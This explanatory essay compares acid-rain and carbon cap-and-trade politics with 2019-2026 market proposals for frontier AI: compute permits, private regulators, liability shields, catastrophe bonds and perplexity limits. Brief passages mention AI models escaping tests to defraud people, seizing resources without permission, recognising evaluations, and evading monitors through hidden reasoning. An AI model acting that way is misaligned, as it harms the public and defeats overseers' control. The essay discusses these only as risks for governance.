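The two descriptions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 337 people in which only the word changed. Among Republicans, 58 percent chose the more expensive flight when the charge was called an offset, and 26 percent did when it was called a tax. Participants wrote down their thoughts as they decided. Those who first thought of reasons to pay the charge usually ended up with more such reasons and chose the more expensive ticket. Republicans tended to think first of reasons to choose the cheaper ticket when the charge was called a tax.

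In the first experiment, the researchers also asked whether the charge should be mandatory. The label affected these answers too, but much less than it affected Republicans' and independents' own choices. Because cap-and-trade is always a law, voluntary purchases are a poor guide to support for it.

State governments seem to have understood the problem with the word "tax". Rabe and Borick (2012) reviewed the climate policies of American states and Canadian provinces and found that an open carbon tax was almost always politically hopeless. Many of these governments priced carbon indirectly and avoided calling it a tax. California's market has lasted, but avoiding the word may not be the main reason. Karapin, in *The Political Viability of Carbon Pricing*, compared it with British Columbia's carbon tax, which also survived strong opposition even though it was openly called a tax. He found strong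 evidence that both were helped by the timing of changes in energy prices and by election results that had other causes.

#### Private companies and public concern

Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan and colleagues studied how people respond to voluntary emissions cuts by companies, a remedy even further from regulation. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021), people of all political views supported cutting emissions more after reading about these efforts. The increase was larger among conservatives and moderates, who considered private action practical and effective.

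Reading about private action also made the same groups less concerned about climate change, which lowered their support for government policy about as much as their belief in private solutions raised it. This seems to conflict with the theory of solution aversion, which predicts that people will take a problem more seriously when the remedy is more attractive. But the experiments measured different things, since a person can accept a temperature forecast and still worry less about it because companies seem to be dealing with the problem. For anyone trying to pass a law, people's level of concern may matter more than whether they accept the forecast.

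#### New tests in 2026

A failed replication gives more reason for caution about framing. An influential study had found that appeals to conservative values such as patriotism could make conservatives more favorable to environmental protection. When Voit and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with preregistered methods, the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of two studies, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The replication tested moral language rather than remedies, so it does not refute Campbell and Kay.

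*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) compared ten messages on the same measures. Short messages could change the attitudes people reported, and different messages worked for Republicans. None reliably increased how much real money participants gave to environmental causes. The message about agreement among scientists changed attitudes most but reduced donations.

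### From survey answers to votes in Congress

People in an experiment read one description of a remedy and hear no argument against it. In 2009, Republican voters heard about cap-and-trade mostly from politicians and broadcasters who called it a tax. Supporters of a bill cannot make opponents use their label for it, and Brulle's index suggests that people pay close attention to what politicians in their own party say.

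Polls regularly find that people like a carbon tax better if the government returns the money to them. This design should appeal to conservatives who worry about the size of government, and Dolšak, Adolph and Prakash's *Policy design and public support for carbon tax* names two prominent Republicans who endorsed it, former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. But a referendum is closer to real politics than a survey, and when voters in Washington, a state that usually votes Democratic, considered a plan of this kind in 2016, it lost badly, as Volts reports.

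Members of Congress answer to party leaders, donors and the fairly small number of people who vote in primaries, not to the average Republican in a survey. Even if half of all Republicans came to support a market remedy, a member whose primary voters mostly did not would be taking a risk by backing it.

Mike Castle of Delaware was one of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey. In 2010 he ran for the Senate as the clear favorite but lost the Republican primary to Christine O'Donnell, a little-known candidate with Tea Party support, who then lost the general election to a Democrat. Skocpol thinks other Republicans still took Castle's defeat as a warning.

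## 2019 to 2026: market-based remedies proposed for AI risk

People have proposed cap-and-trade for AI despite its defeat in Congress. Two plans from early 2026 would let AI companies trade permits for compute. Other market-based proposals have little in common with the Acid Rain Program. Some would have private regulators compete for customers, and others would make AI companies buy insurance or pay for one another's disasters. None of these sets a fixed limit on total compute or risk.

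### Permits to train models

The plan closest to the sulfur program comes from Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. It would work like this:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, judging by how much compute they use and other signs of what the model will be able to do.
2. The regulator caps the total compute for those runs over a set period and auctions permits.
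3. Independent evaluators examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings determine a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs for a given amount of compute.
4. Developers buy and sell permits among themselves.
5. The regulator audits developers at random and punishes violations with escalating penalties.

Developers would pay for the permits. They could train less, buy more permits or improve their safeguards. Cloud companies already meter compute to bill for it, so the regulator would not have to invent a way to measure it.

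Christoph gives no figures, so this example of how the multiplier works uses invented ones. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, each covering 10<sup>24</sup> operations at a multiplier of 1, and permits trade at $1 million each. Two developers each plan a training run of 50 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

| Developer | Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with strong safeguards | 0.8 | 40 | $40 million |
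| B, with weak safeguards | 1.5 | 75 | $75 million |
| B, after improving them | 1.1 | 55 | $55 million |

At first the two developers need 115 permits between them, so they cannot both go ahead as planned. B could shrink its run or improve its safeguards. Better safeguards would reduce the permits it needs by 20, so it could spend up to $20 million on them and still save money. Both runs would then fit under the cap. A plain cap on compute would give B no such reason to spend on safety.

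The multiplier also makes the cap less firm. If evaluators gave both developers a multiplier of 0.5, the same 100 permits would cover twice as much compute. The plan caps risk-weighted compute, and the weights depend on the evaluators' judgment. The Acid Rain Program didn't require anyone to rate the plants, because a ton of SO2 used up one allowance whichever plant emitted it.

Bank regulators face a similar problem, because they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and someone has to decide how risky each kind of asset is. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies this risk weighting to AI, but uses it to set safety requirements rather than to create tradable permits. It scales a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how widely it can reach into other systems. A powerful model in a sealed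 test environment still gets a minimum score for reach, because a company could connect it to the outside world quickly.

The autonomy score is relative to the most autonomous system built so far. An unchanged model's score would therefore fall whenever a rival set a new record for autonomy, even though the model was no safer. Such scores may be acceptable for comparing companies at one moment, but a cap based on them would loosen as AI advanced.

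Christoph concedes the most basic objection, that "Compute is not harm". Whether compute is a sound unit to cap is a large, separate question. Christoph also expects developers to split their training runs to stay below the threshold, and worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research. *LLM Harms* (2025) adds that it would be hard to enforce such rules worldwide, tell beneficial projects from harmful ones, and avoid stifling open research. It calls for pilot programs first.

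Christoph replies that financial regulators already deal with gaming and imperfect measurement, and that an imperfect price is better than none. The article's main evidence is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions in the sectors it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, though the market may not have caused all of that fall. The example suggests that a market can recover from a poor first cap if somebody has the power to change it. Congress never gave the EPA that power for sulfur.

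### Permits to run models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose limiting the power that companies use to run finished models for customers, but not the power they use to train them. They aim to reduce AI's energy use and emissions and to help smaller companies and academics compete. They also worry about a few companies controlling very powerful AI, but they don't aim to prevent a catastrophe. Their plan would allow a company to train a dangerous model with as much compute as it liked.

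The government would give each large company free allowances for the year. Companies could trade them or bank them, and those that used more power than their allowances covered would face harsh penalties. The formula for a company's allowances is:

Allowances = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured by the number of operations its models perform. B is the benchmark, the power that a fairly efficient company would use per operation. C is an adjustment that is normally 1. The government could raise it to reward clean energy, for example, or lower it for a company that broke the rules the year before.

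Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computation, so each receives 100 allowances. The more efficient company uses 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, so it needs 80 allowances and can sell 20. The other uses 1.2, so it needs 120 and has to buy 20. Each can save money by becoming more efficient.

If both companies double their output the next year, though, the formula gives them a total of 400 allowances instead of 200, and their total power use can double too. The plan therefore has no fixed total unless the government lowers the benchmark or the adjustment fast enough to cancel the industry's growth. In this respect it is more like the EPA's lead program, which limited the average grams of lead per gallon but not the number of gallons. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programs, in which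 total emissions can rise as an industry grows, and by that definition their plan looks more like a credit program.

They also offer a proof that companies would perform fewer operations under the plan. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations suffers a loss of 1/*x*<sup>*k*</sup> from imperfect AI performance, where *k* is a positive constant, and pays a cost *a* for each operation. The company minimizes the sum of the two by choosing

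*x* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>

With trading, each operation also uses up allowances that the company could have sold for a price *b*, so the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>

which is always smaller. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1, for instance, the company cuts its operations from 10 units to about 3.

The mathematics is right, but the proof treats the company's allowances as fixed, while the allocation formula gives more allowances to companies that perform more operations. A company exactly at the benchmark, with an adjustment of 1, would get back in allowances what each operation cost it, so its extra cost would be zero and it would return to 10 units. A company more efficient than the benchmark would profit from each additional operation and have a reason to perform more than 10. Bornstein and Bedi mention averaging output over two years,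 as the European Union does, but that would only delay this effect. The plan would probably make computation more efficient, but it might not reduce the total.

The strongest objection discussed in the paper is that limits on AI could slow economic growth and cost the United States its lead over China. Companies might also move to countries without limits. To address these concerns, the plan exempts training and gives allowances away according to output. This makes the plan much easier for companies to accept, but it is also why the plan does not limit the industry's total.

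### Licensed private regulators

In December 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed letting private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the idea at greater length. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

They think existing approaches fail in two ways. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn their goals into detailed rules for AI and cannot keep up with its development. Industry bodies have more of that knowledge, but they aren't accountable to voters, and many of the choices in regulating AI are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation.

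Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted. An outcome could be a number, such as the rate at which a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars. Private regulators would apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieved the outcome. AI companies, and businesses that use AI, would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. A private regulator for banks might build software that continually samples and checks the banks' transactions. The government would audit the private regulators and could take away their licenses.

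As in the sulfur program, the government decides on the result and leaves the method to others. But the market here is for regulators' services, and nothing limits the total harm. If twice as many companies used AI and each met its standard, total harm could double.

Companies could hire the most lenient regulator, an obvious danger. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results against the required outcomes. That could work well for fraud, because a bank has many transactions to check. It would be much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, since careful and careless regulators would both have perfect records until one occurred. The government would have to judge regulators' methods instead, which requires technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark assume it lacks. They acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

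A registry could supply some of that knowledge. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates a 2023 proposal that developers register their most advanced models with the government. They would confidentially disclose the compute and data they had used, the tests they had run, and the capabilities and risks they knew about. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, so the government could largely halt its commercial use by suspending the registration. Registration is a conventional rule, unlike regulatory markets, and Hadfield presents the two as complementary.

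### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers that volunteer for private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audits would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for other kinds of harm, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people on its own.

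Developers would pay for certification, and victims would bear part of the cost because they could no longer recover damages from a certified developer that had merely been careless about misuse.

Ball wants to replace lawsuits for several reasons. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, among many others. Only about half the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. Judges and juries without expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Ball also compares AI to the telephone, since people swindled by phone can't sue the phone company.

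The telephone comparison is flawed because a phone company can do little to stop a swindler in the middle of a call, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests. Ball lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

#### SB 813 in California

California's legislature took up a similar plan, SB 813, in 2025. Ball was a fellow at the bill's sponsor, Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifying organizations. The first version offered more protection from liability than Ball had proposed. Nobody who developed or used a certified model would be liable for injuries or property damage it caused, except for intentional misconduct.

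The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) makes the strongest case against it. Suppose a company buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, under the bill the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee's analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and that a certified company would gain little by looking for dangers its certifier had missed. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. Business groups also opposed it, partly because they thought its standards were vague and gave industry too small a role.

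Academics and other AI experts who supported the bill answered that the technology changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. Under Ball's framework, if a certifier lost its license for negligence, all its customers would lose their protection, which would give developers a reason to choose a strict certifier over a lenient one. This works only if the government discovers the negligence in time. The government might also hesitate to revoke a license if careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

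In April 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care, but a victim could present evidence that it had not. The bill stalled in another committee that May. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would try again with a different form of legal protection.

The Senate approved the new version by 31 to 7 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records an Assembly vote of 67 to 6 on August 30, and the governor signed the bill on September 9.

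By then the liability shield was gone. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for approving independent auditors. Developers do not have to hire one. An auditor may charge the company it examines, but the fee may not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The consumer lawyers had said courts could already do something close to this.

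#### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut went a little further. On May 27, 2026, it enacted a law that covers many AI issues (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). One section orders a pilot program with up to five independent verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). The legislature also passed a second bill with a version of the pilot in which, Fathom reports, companies that pass verification can use it as supporting evidence in private lawsuits. Virginia only ordered a study, with a report due on November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*).

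Hadfield praised the Connecticut pilot as "what smart AI governance looks like in practice". But the pilot does not require companies to hire a verifier, which is a central part of regulatory markets. It also offers developers a piece of favorable evidence instead of the immunity Ball proposed, which would be worth much more to them. The states have adopted private inspection without a strong requirement or incentive to use it, so these laws will not test either proposal well.

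### Companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Ball wants to reduce developers' liability for misuse, while *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes extending liability for the largest disasters to the whole industry. The main reason for extending it is the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it.

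Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage and could pay at most $100 billion. Spending $200 million a year on safety would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500 million in damage a year. But the company itself would save an average of only $50 million a year, because victims would bear the other $900 billion. If it cares only about its profits, it will not take the precaution. Competition makes this worse, because the company could use the money and compute it spends on safety to get ahead of its rivals instead.

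Friedman proposes that when a company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. States already do something similar with insurance companies, which pay into funds that cover the customers of an insurer that fails. A formula would set each company's share based on how risky it was, and might include its compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The state would have to write this formula, and courts would still decide who had caused the harm.

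If the company in the example had four rivals that could also pay $100 billion each, the precaution would be worth this much to each group:

| Who bears the damage | Amount | Annual value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Its four rivals | $400 billion | $200 million |
| Victims without compensation | $500 billion | $250 million |

The five companies together would now save $250 million a year from a precaution that costs $200 million. The rivals could press the company to take it or offer to pay part of the cost, much as Coase's farmer would pay the rancher to keep a smaller herd. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools that make AI safer and perhaps form a joint insurance fund, as many large law firms have done. Congress might have to exempt these agreements from antitrust law.

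The standard objection is moral hazard: people take more risks when others will pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money. The company would then lose as much as it does under present law, so its incentive to be careful would be no weaker. Friedman is reluctant to insist on this rule, because a failing company might be close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to someone less careful. If the rivals paid earlier, they could treat the money as a loan. Any remaining moral hazard would also give them a stronger reason to watch one another.

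It is less clear whether rivals could monitor one another well enough, because AI companies guard their research closely and the most dangerous mistakes might be in the work they most want to hide. The plan also couldn't cover the losses from a very large disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the five companies in the example could pay about 3 percent of that. If a disaster destroyed the companies or the courts, nobody would pay.

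Friedman's plan also depends on courts holding a company liable. If Ball's protection covered the misuse that led to a catastrophe, the rest of the industry would have no unpaid judgment to share.

### Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

A government could instead require AI companies to arrange cover before a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests making cover a condition of a license, as it is for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to be careful even if they could never pay for a disaster themselves.

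Ordinary insurers can't easily cover extreme AI disasters. They set prices using records of past losses, and these disasters have no such record. A single disaster could also cost more than any insurer has.

AI Frontiers therefore proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The AI developer would pay them a high annual return. If a type of disaster specified in the contract occurred, the money would go toward the damages and the investors would lose some or all of it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would help set the return, so safer developers would pay less. To make this possible, developers would have to disclose information about their risks and accept outside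 audits.

The contract also needs a trigger for payment. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow quick payment but might not coincide with real damage. Paying once losses across the industry pass some level would avoid arguments over who was responsible but weaken each developer's incentive. One compromise would set the money aside when the measurable event occurs and release it once a court confirms liability.

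AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and hard to judge, they would want to be paid that 2 percent plus another four to six times as much, or 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of coverage.

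That is tiny compared with the harm the bonds are meant to address. The whole industry's bonds would have covered less than half of one percent of the roughly $125 billion in damage caused by Hurricane Katrina. The incentive would be small too. For a developer with $100 million of cover, the difference between paying 10 percent and 14 percent is $4 million a year, while AI Frontiers estimates that the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

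AI Frontiers replies that this is only a starting point, and that legal requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even that would be at most 4 percent of Katrina's cost. A serious AI disaster would also probably cause AI companies' shares to crash, so investors who also owned those shares would lose twice. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

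According to AI Frontiers, investors' refusal to buy the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign that the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might refuse simply because they had no better way of estimating the risk than the insurers did.

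## Whether frontier AI can be capped and traded like sulfur dioxide

A sulfur allowance covered one ton of SO2 whoever held it, so utilities could trade allowances without changing total emissions. Christoph's compute permits would copy this design, which suited sulfur for several reasons:

- The unit kept its meaning. A ton of SO2 was the same thing in 2010 as in 1995.
- Instruments on each smokestack measured emissions directly.
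- The harm grew roughly in proportion to total emissions, although it also mattered where they came from.
- The market had many traders with different costs. Phase I alone covered 110 power plants.
- Utilities already knew how to cut sulfur, by installing scrubbers or buying cleaner coal.

Frontier AI comes closest to sulfur on measurement and differs most on the unit.

### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

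*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits a year, each for 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as in the earlier example of Christoph's plan. The table measures effective training by the number of permits it would have taken at the start:

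| Years after the start | Effective training with 100 permits | Permits that would hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 600 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 21,600 | 0.5 |

To keep effective training constant, the regulator would have to shrink the cap by 83 percent a year, or about 14 percent a month. After three years, the cap would be about 0.5 percent of its original level. By comparison, Congress gave utilities ten years to cut SO2 emissions to about half their 1980 level.

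Errors in the estimate would also compound. If the regulator divided the cap by six each year while algorithms improved tenfold a year, effective training would nearly triple in two years. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, it would fall to a quarter of its starting level over the same period.

There may be no single rate of efficiency improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a new model design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A shrinking cap would push developers toward smaller runs, where some of their best methods work less well, so a sixfold cut each year might be harsher than the regulator intended.

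Banking would also cause trouble, because a developer that saved a compute permit for a year could do six times as much effective training with it, whereas an allowance saved by a utility still covered only one ton of emissions. The regulator would have to make permits expire or shrink the saved ones on the same schedule as the cap.

By December 2026, training compute had become a poor guide to an AI model's capability. That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), the threshold that California and New York laws use to define a frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, although it expects this would affect its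 own models more than most rivals'.

The disclosure leaves some doubt about the strongest models. A user on the forum LessWrong replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that "most" would still be true if a few of them had used more.

### What a compute meter can measure

Christoph compares metering compute to measuring emissions at the smokestack. But cloud companies meter their chips by the hour, and the number of operations a chip performs in an hour depends on the software and the precision of the arithmetic. A developer that owns its data centers also has no cloud company to check its figures, so the regulator would need access to the developer's machines or records.

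Outsiders have struggled to estimate these figures without such access. In January 2026 Bornstein and Bedi estimated that training a leading model takes close to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than a tenth of that.

The regulator would also have to decide which compute counts. A power plant needed an allowance for each ton of SO2, whatever its electricity was for, but an AI company can use the same chips to train a stronger model, test its safety or answer customers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but would discourage safety research. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, but would rather count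 harmless work by mistake than miss work that makes models more capable.

Secrecy makes all this harder to check. Utilities revealed little to competitors by reporting their sulfur emissions, but AI companies treat their training methods as some of their most valuable secrets. When the research organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld it because it could help other developers move faster.

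Confidential inspection could solve much of this, because a regulator can count permits without publishing a company's methods. METR saw the evidence and could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. This plan is voluntary, whereas Congress required smokestack monitors.

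### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a regulator could try to limit capability itself. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

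Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely choices. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

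OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores must be losses rather than perplexities, since a perplexity can't be below 1.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should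 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on perplexity has a large advantage over a limit on compute because it would not weaken as algorithms improved. When a better algorithm produces a better pretrained model, the model's perplexity falls. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute for this reason.

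Loss scores from different companies are comparable only if every company tests on the same text in the same way. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have similar overall capabilities, but the companies tested them on different texts and got losses of 0.237 and 0.761, respectively. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could create a shared test fairly easily.

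### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. These figures for OpenAI's models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's reply. The capability scores combine many tests, and higher is better:

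| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have restricted very little for most of that time.

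Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how they finish pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look less capable is harder, because the company has to either sell a worse product or lie about it. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never used the letter Z could be highly capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training method for reasons that might be genuine.

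The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Heavy training will strengthen any bad behavior that a developer accidentally rewards. Kaplan compared the misbehavior scores of four recent Claude models that had gone through similar later training. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest pretrained model to 2.67 for the largest.

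This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. It covers four models from one company, and the best-behaved one was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI reasonably worries that bad behavior will become harder to catch as loss falls, because models can do more without writing out the reasoning that developers rely on to monitor them. Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve as well.

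The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki had also called for "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list four problems raised in his essay, including advances outside pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also test finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators. Kaplan also supports waiting some days before using a new model for capabilities research.

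Neither company proposed trading, and perplexity would be hard to trade because it is a score for one model and cannot be meaningfully added across models. Like the old rate standards for power plants, a limit on perplexity would restrict each model without capping a total. Companies could in principle trade the right to train one model past the limit, but the limit is meant to keep everyone from passing it until monitoring improves.

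### When a trade increases the danger

Compute can be added up and divided into permits, but the risk from it may not be proportional to the amount used. Suppose two developers hold 50 permits each, and each plans one training run with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. If the first developer instead buys all the permits and does one run twice as large, and the risk rises with the square of a run's size, the chance is 4 percent. The trade would then about double the risk without changing total compute.

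If the larger run had only a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the trade would instead have made everyone safer, perhaps because fewer companies would have a dangerous model to lose control of or let thieves steal. No one knows which case is closer to the truth, so a regulator could not tell whether to encourage such trades.

Differences in efficiency are a more systematic problem. Christoph writes that trading allocates scarce compute "to the highest-value uses". The highest bidder will often be the developer that can get the most capability from each operation. If one developer's algorithms are twice as efficient as another's, splitting 100 permits equally between them yields 150 units of effective training, while selling all 100 to the more efficient developer yields 200. To the extent that capability makes a model dangerous, the market will tend to move permits to where they do the most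 harm.

Sulfur trading had a milder version of this problem when allowances moved to plants upwind of large cities. But the harm downwind came from a continuing flow of pollution, and a utility that exceeded its allowances had to make up the missing tons later. A developer cannot make up for a catastrophe by training less the next year. The owner of a dangerous model can also copy it and run it for years after training ends.

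### A market with a handful of traders

Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly, because few companies can afford the billions of dollars' worth of chips it requires. A permit market with so few participants would have few trades and no reliable price. One large permit holder could keep the price high by refusing to sell, like plant A in the first example.

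The traders would also be direct rivals, unlike most of the utilities in the sulfur market. A Wisconsin utility that sold allowances to the Tennessee Valley Authority did not expect to lose its customers to Tennessee, but an AI company that sold permits would be helping a competitor build a better model. Suppose a permit is worth $10 million to company A and $15 million to company B. Normally they would trade. But if A expects B's stronger model to cost it $8 million in lost sales, A will not accept less than $18 million, which is more than B will pay. A might even buy permits it has no use for, just to keep them from B.

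This would not undermine the cap, but it would remove much of the reason to allow trading. The government could hold back some permits for a yearly auction, as Congress did with sulfur dioxide, and limit how many one company could buy. Those rules would help new companies, but the regulator would decide more of the allocation itself.

However, direct agreements are easier with so few companies, because five chief executives can negotiate shared limits in a way that the owners of 110 power plants could not have.

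### No scrubber for AI risk

When sulfur became expensive to emit, utilities responded in ways that reduced acid rain. A price on compute would instead encourage companies to look for algorithms that achieve the same capability with fewer operations, which would save permits without making the models safer.

After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek developed more efficient methods and nearly matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the restrictions encouraged this, which they count in favor of limiting compute because they want to save energy. But if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, the example suggests that a cap could speed up the efficiency gains that make it less effective.

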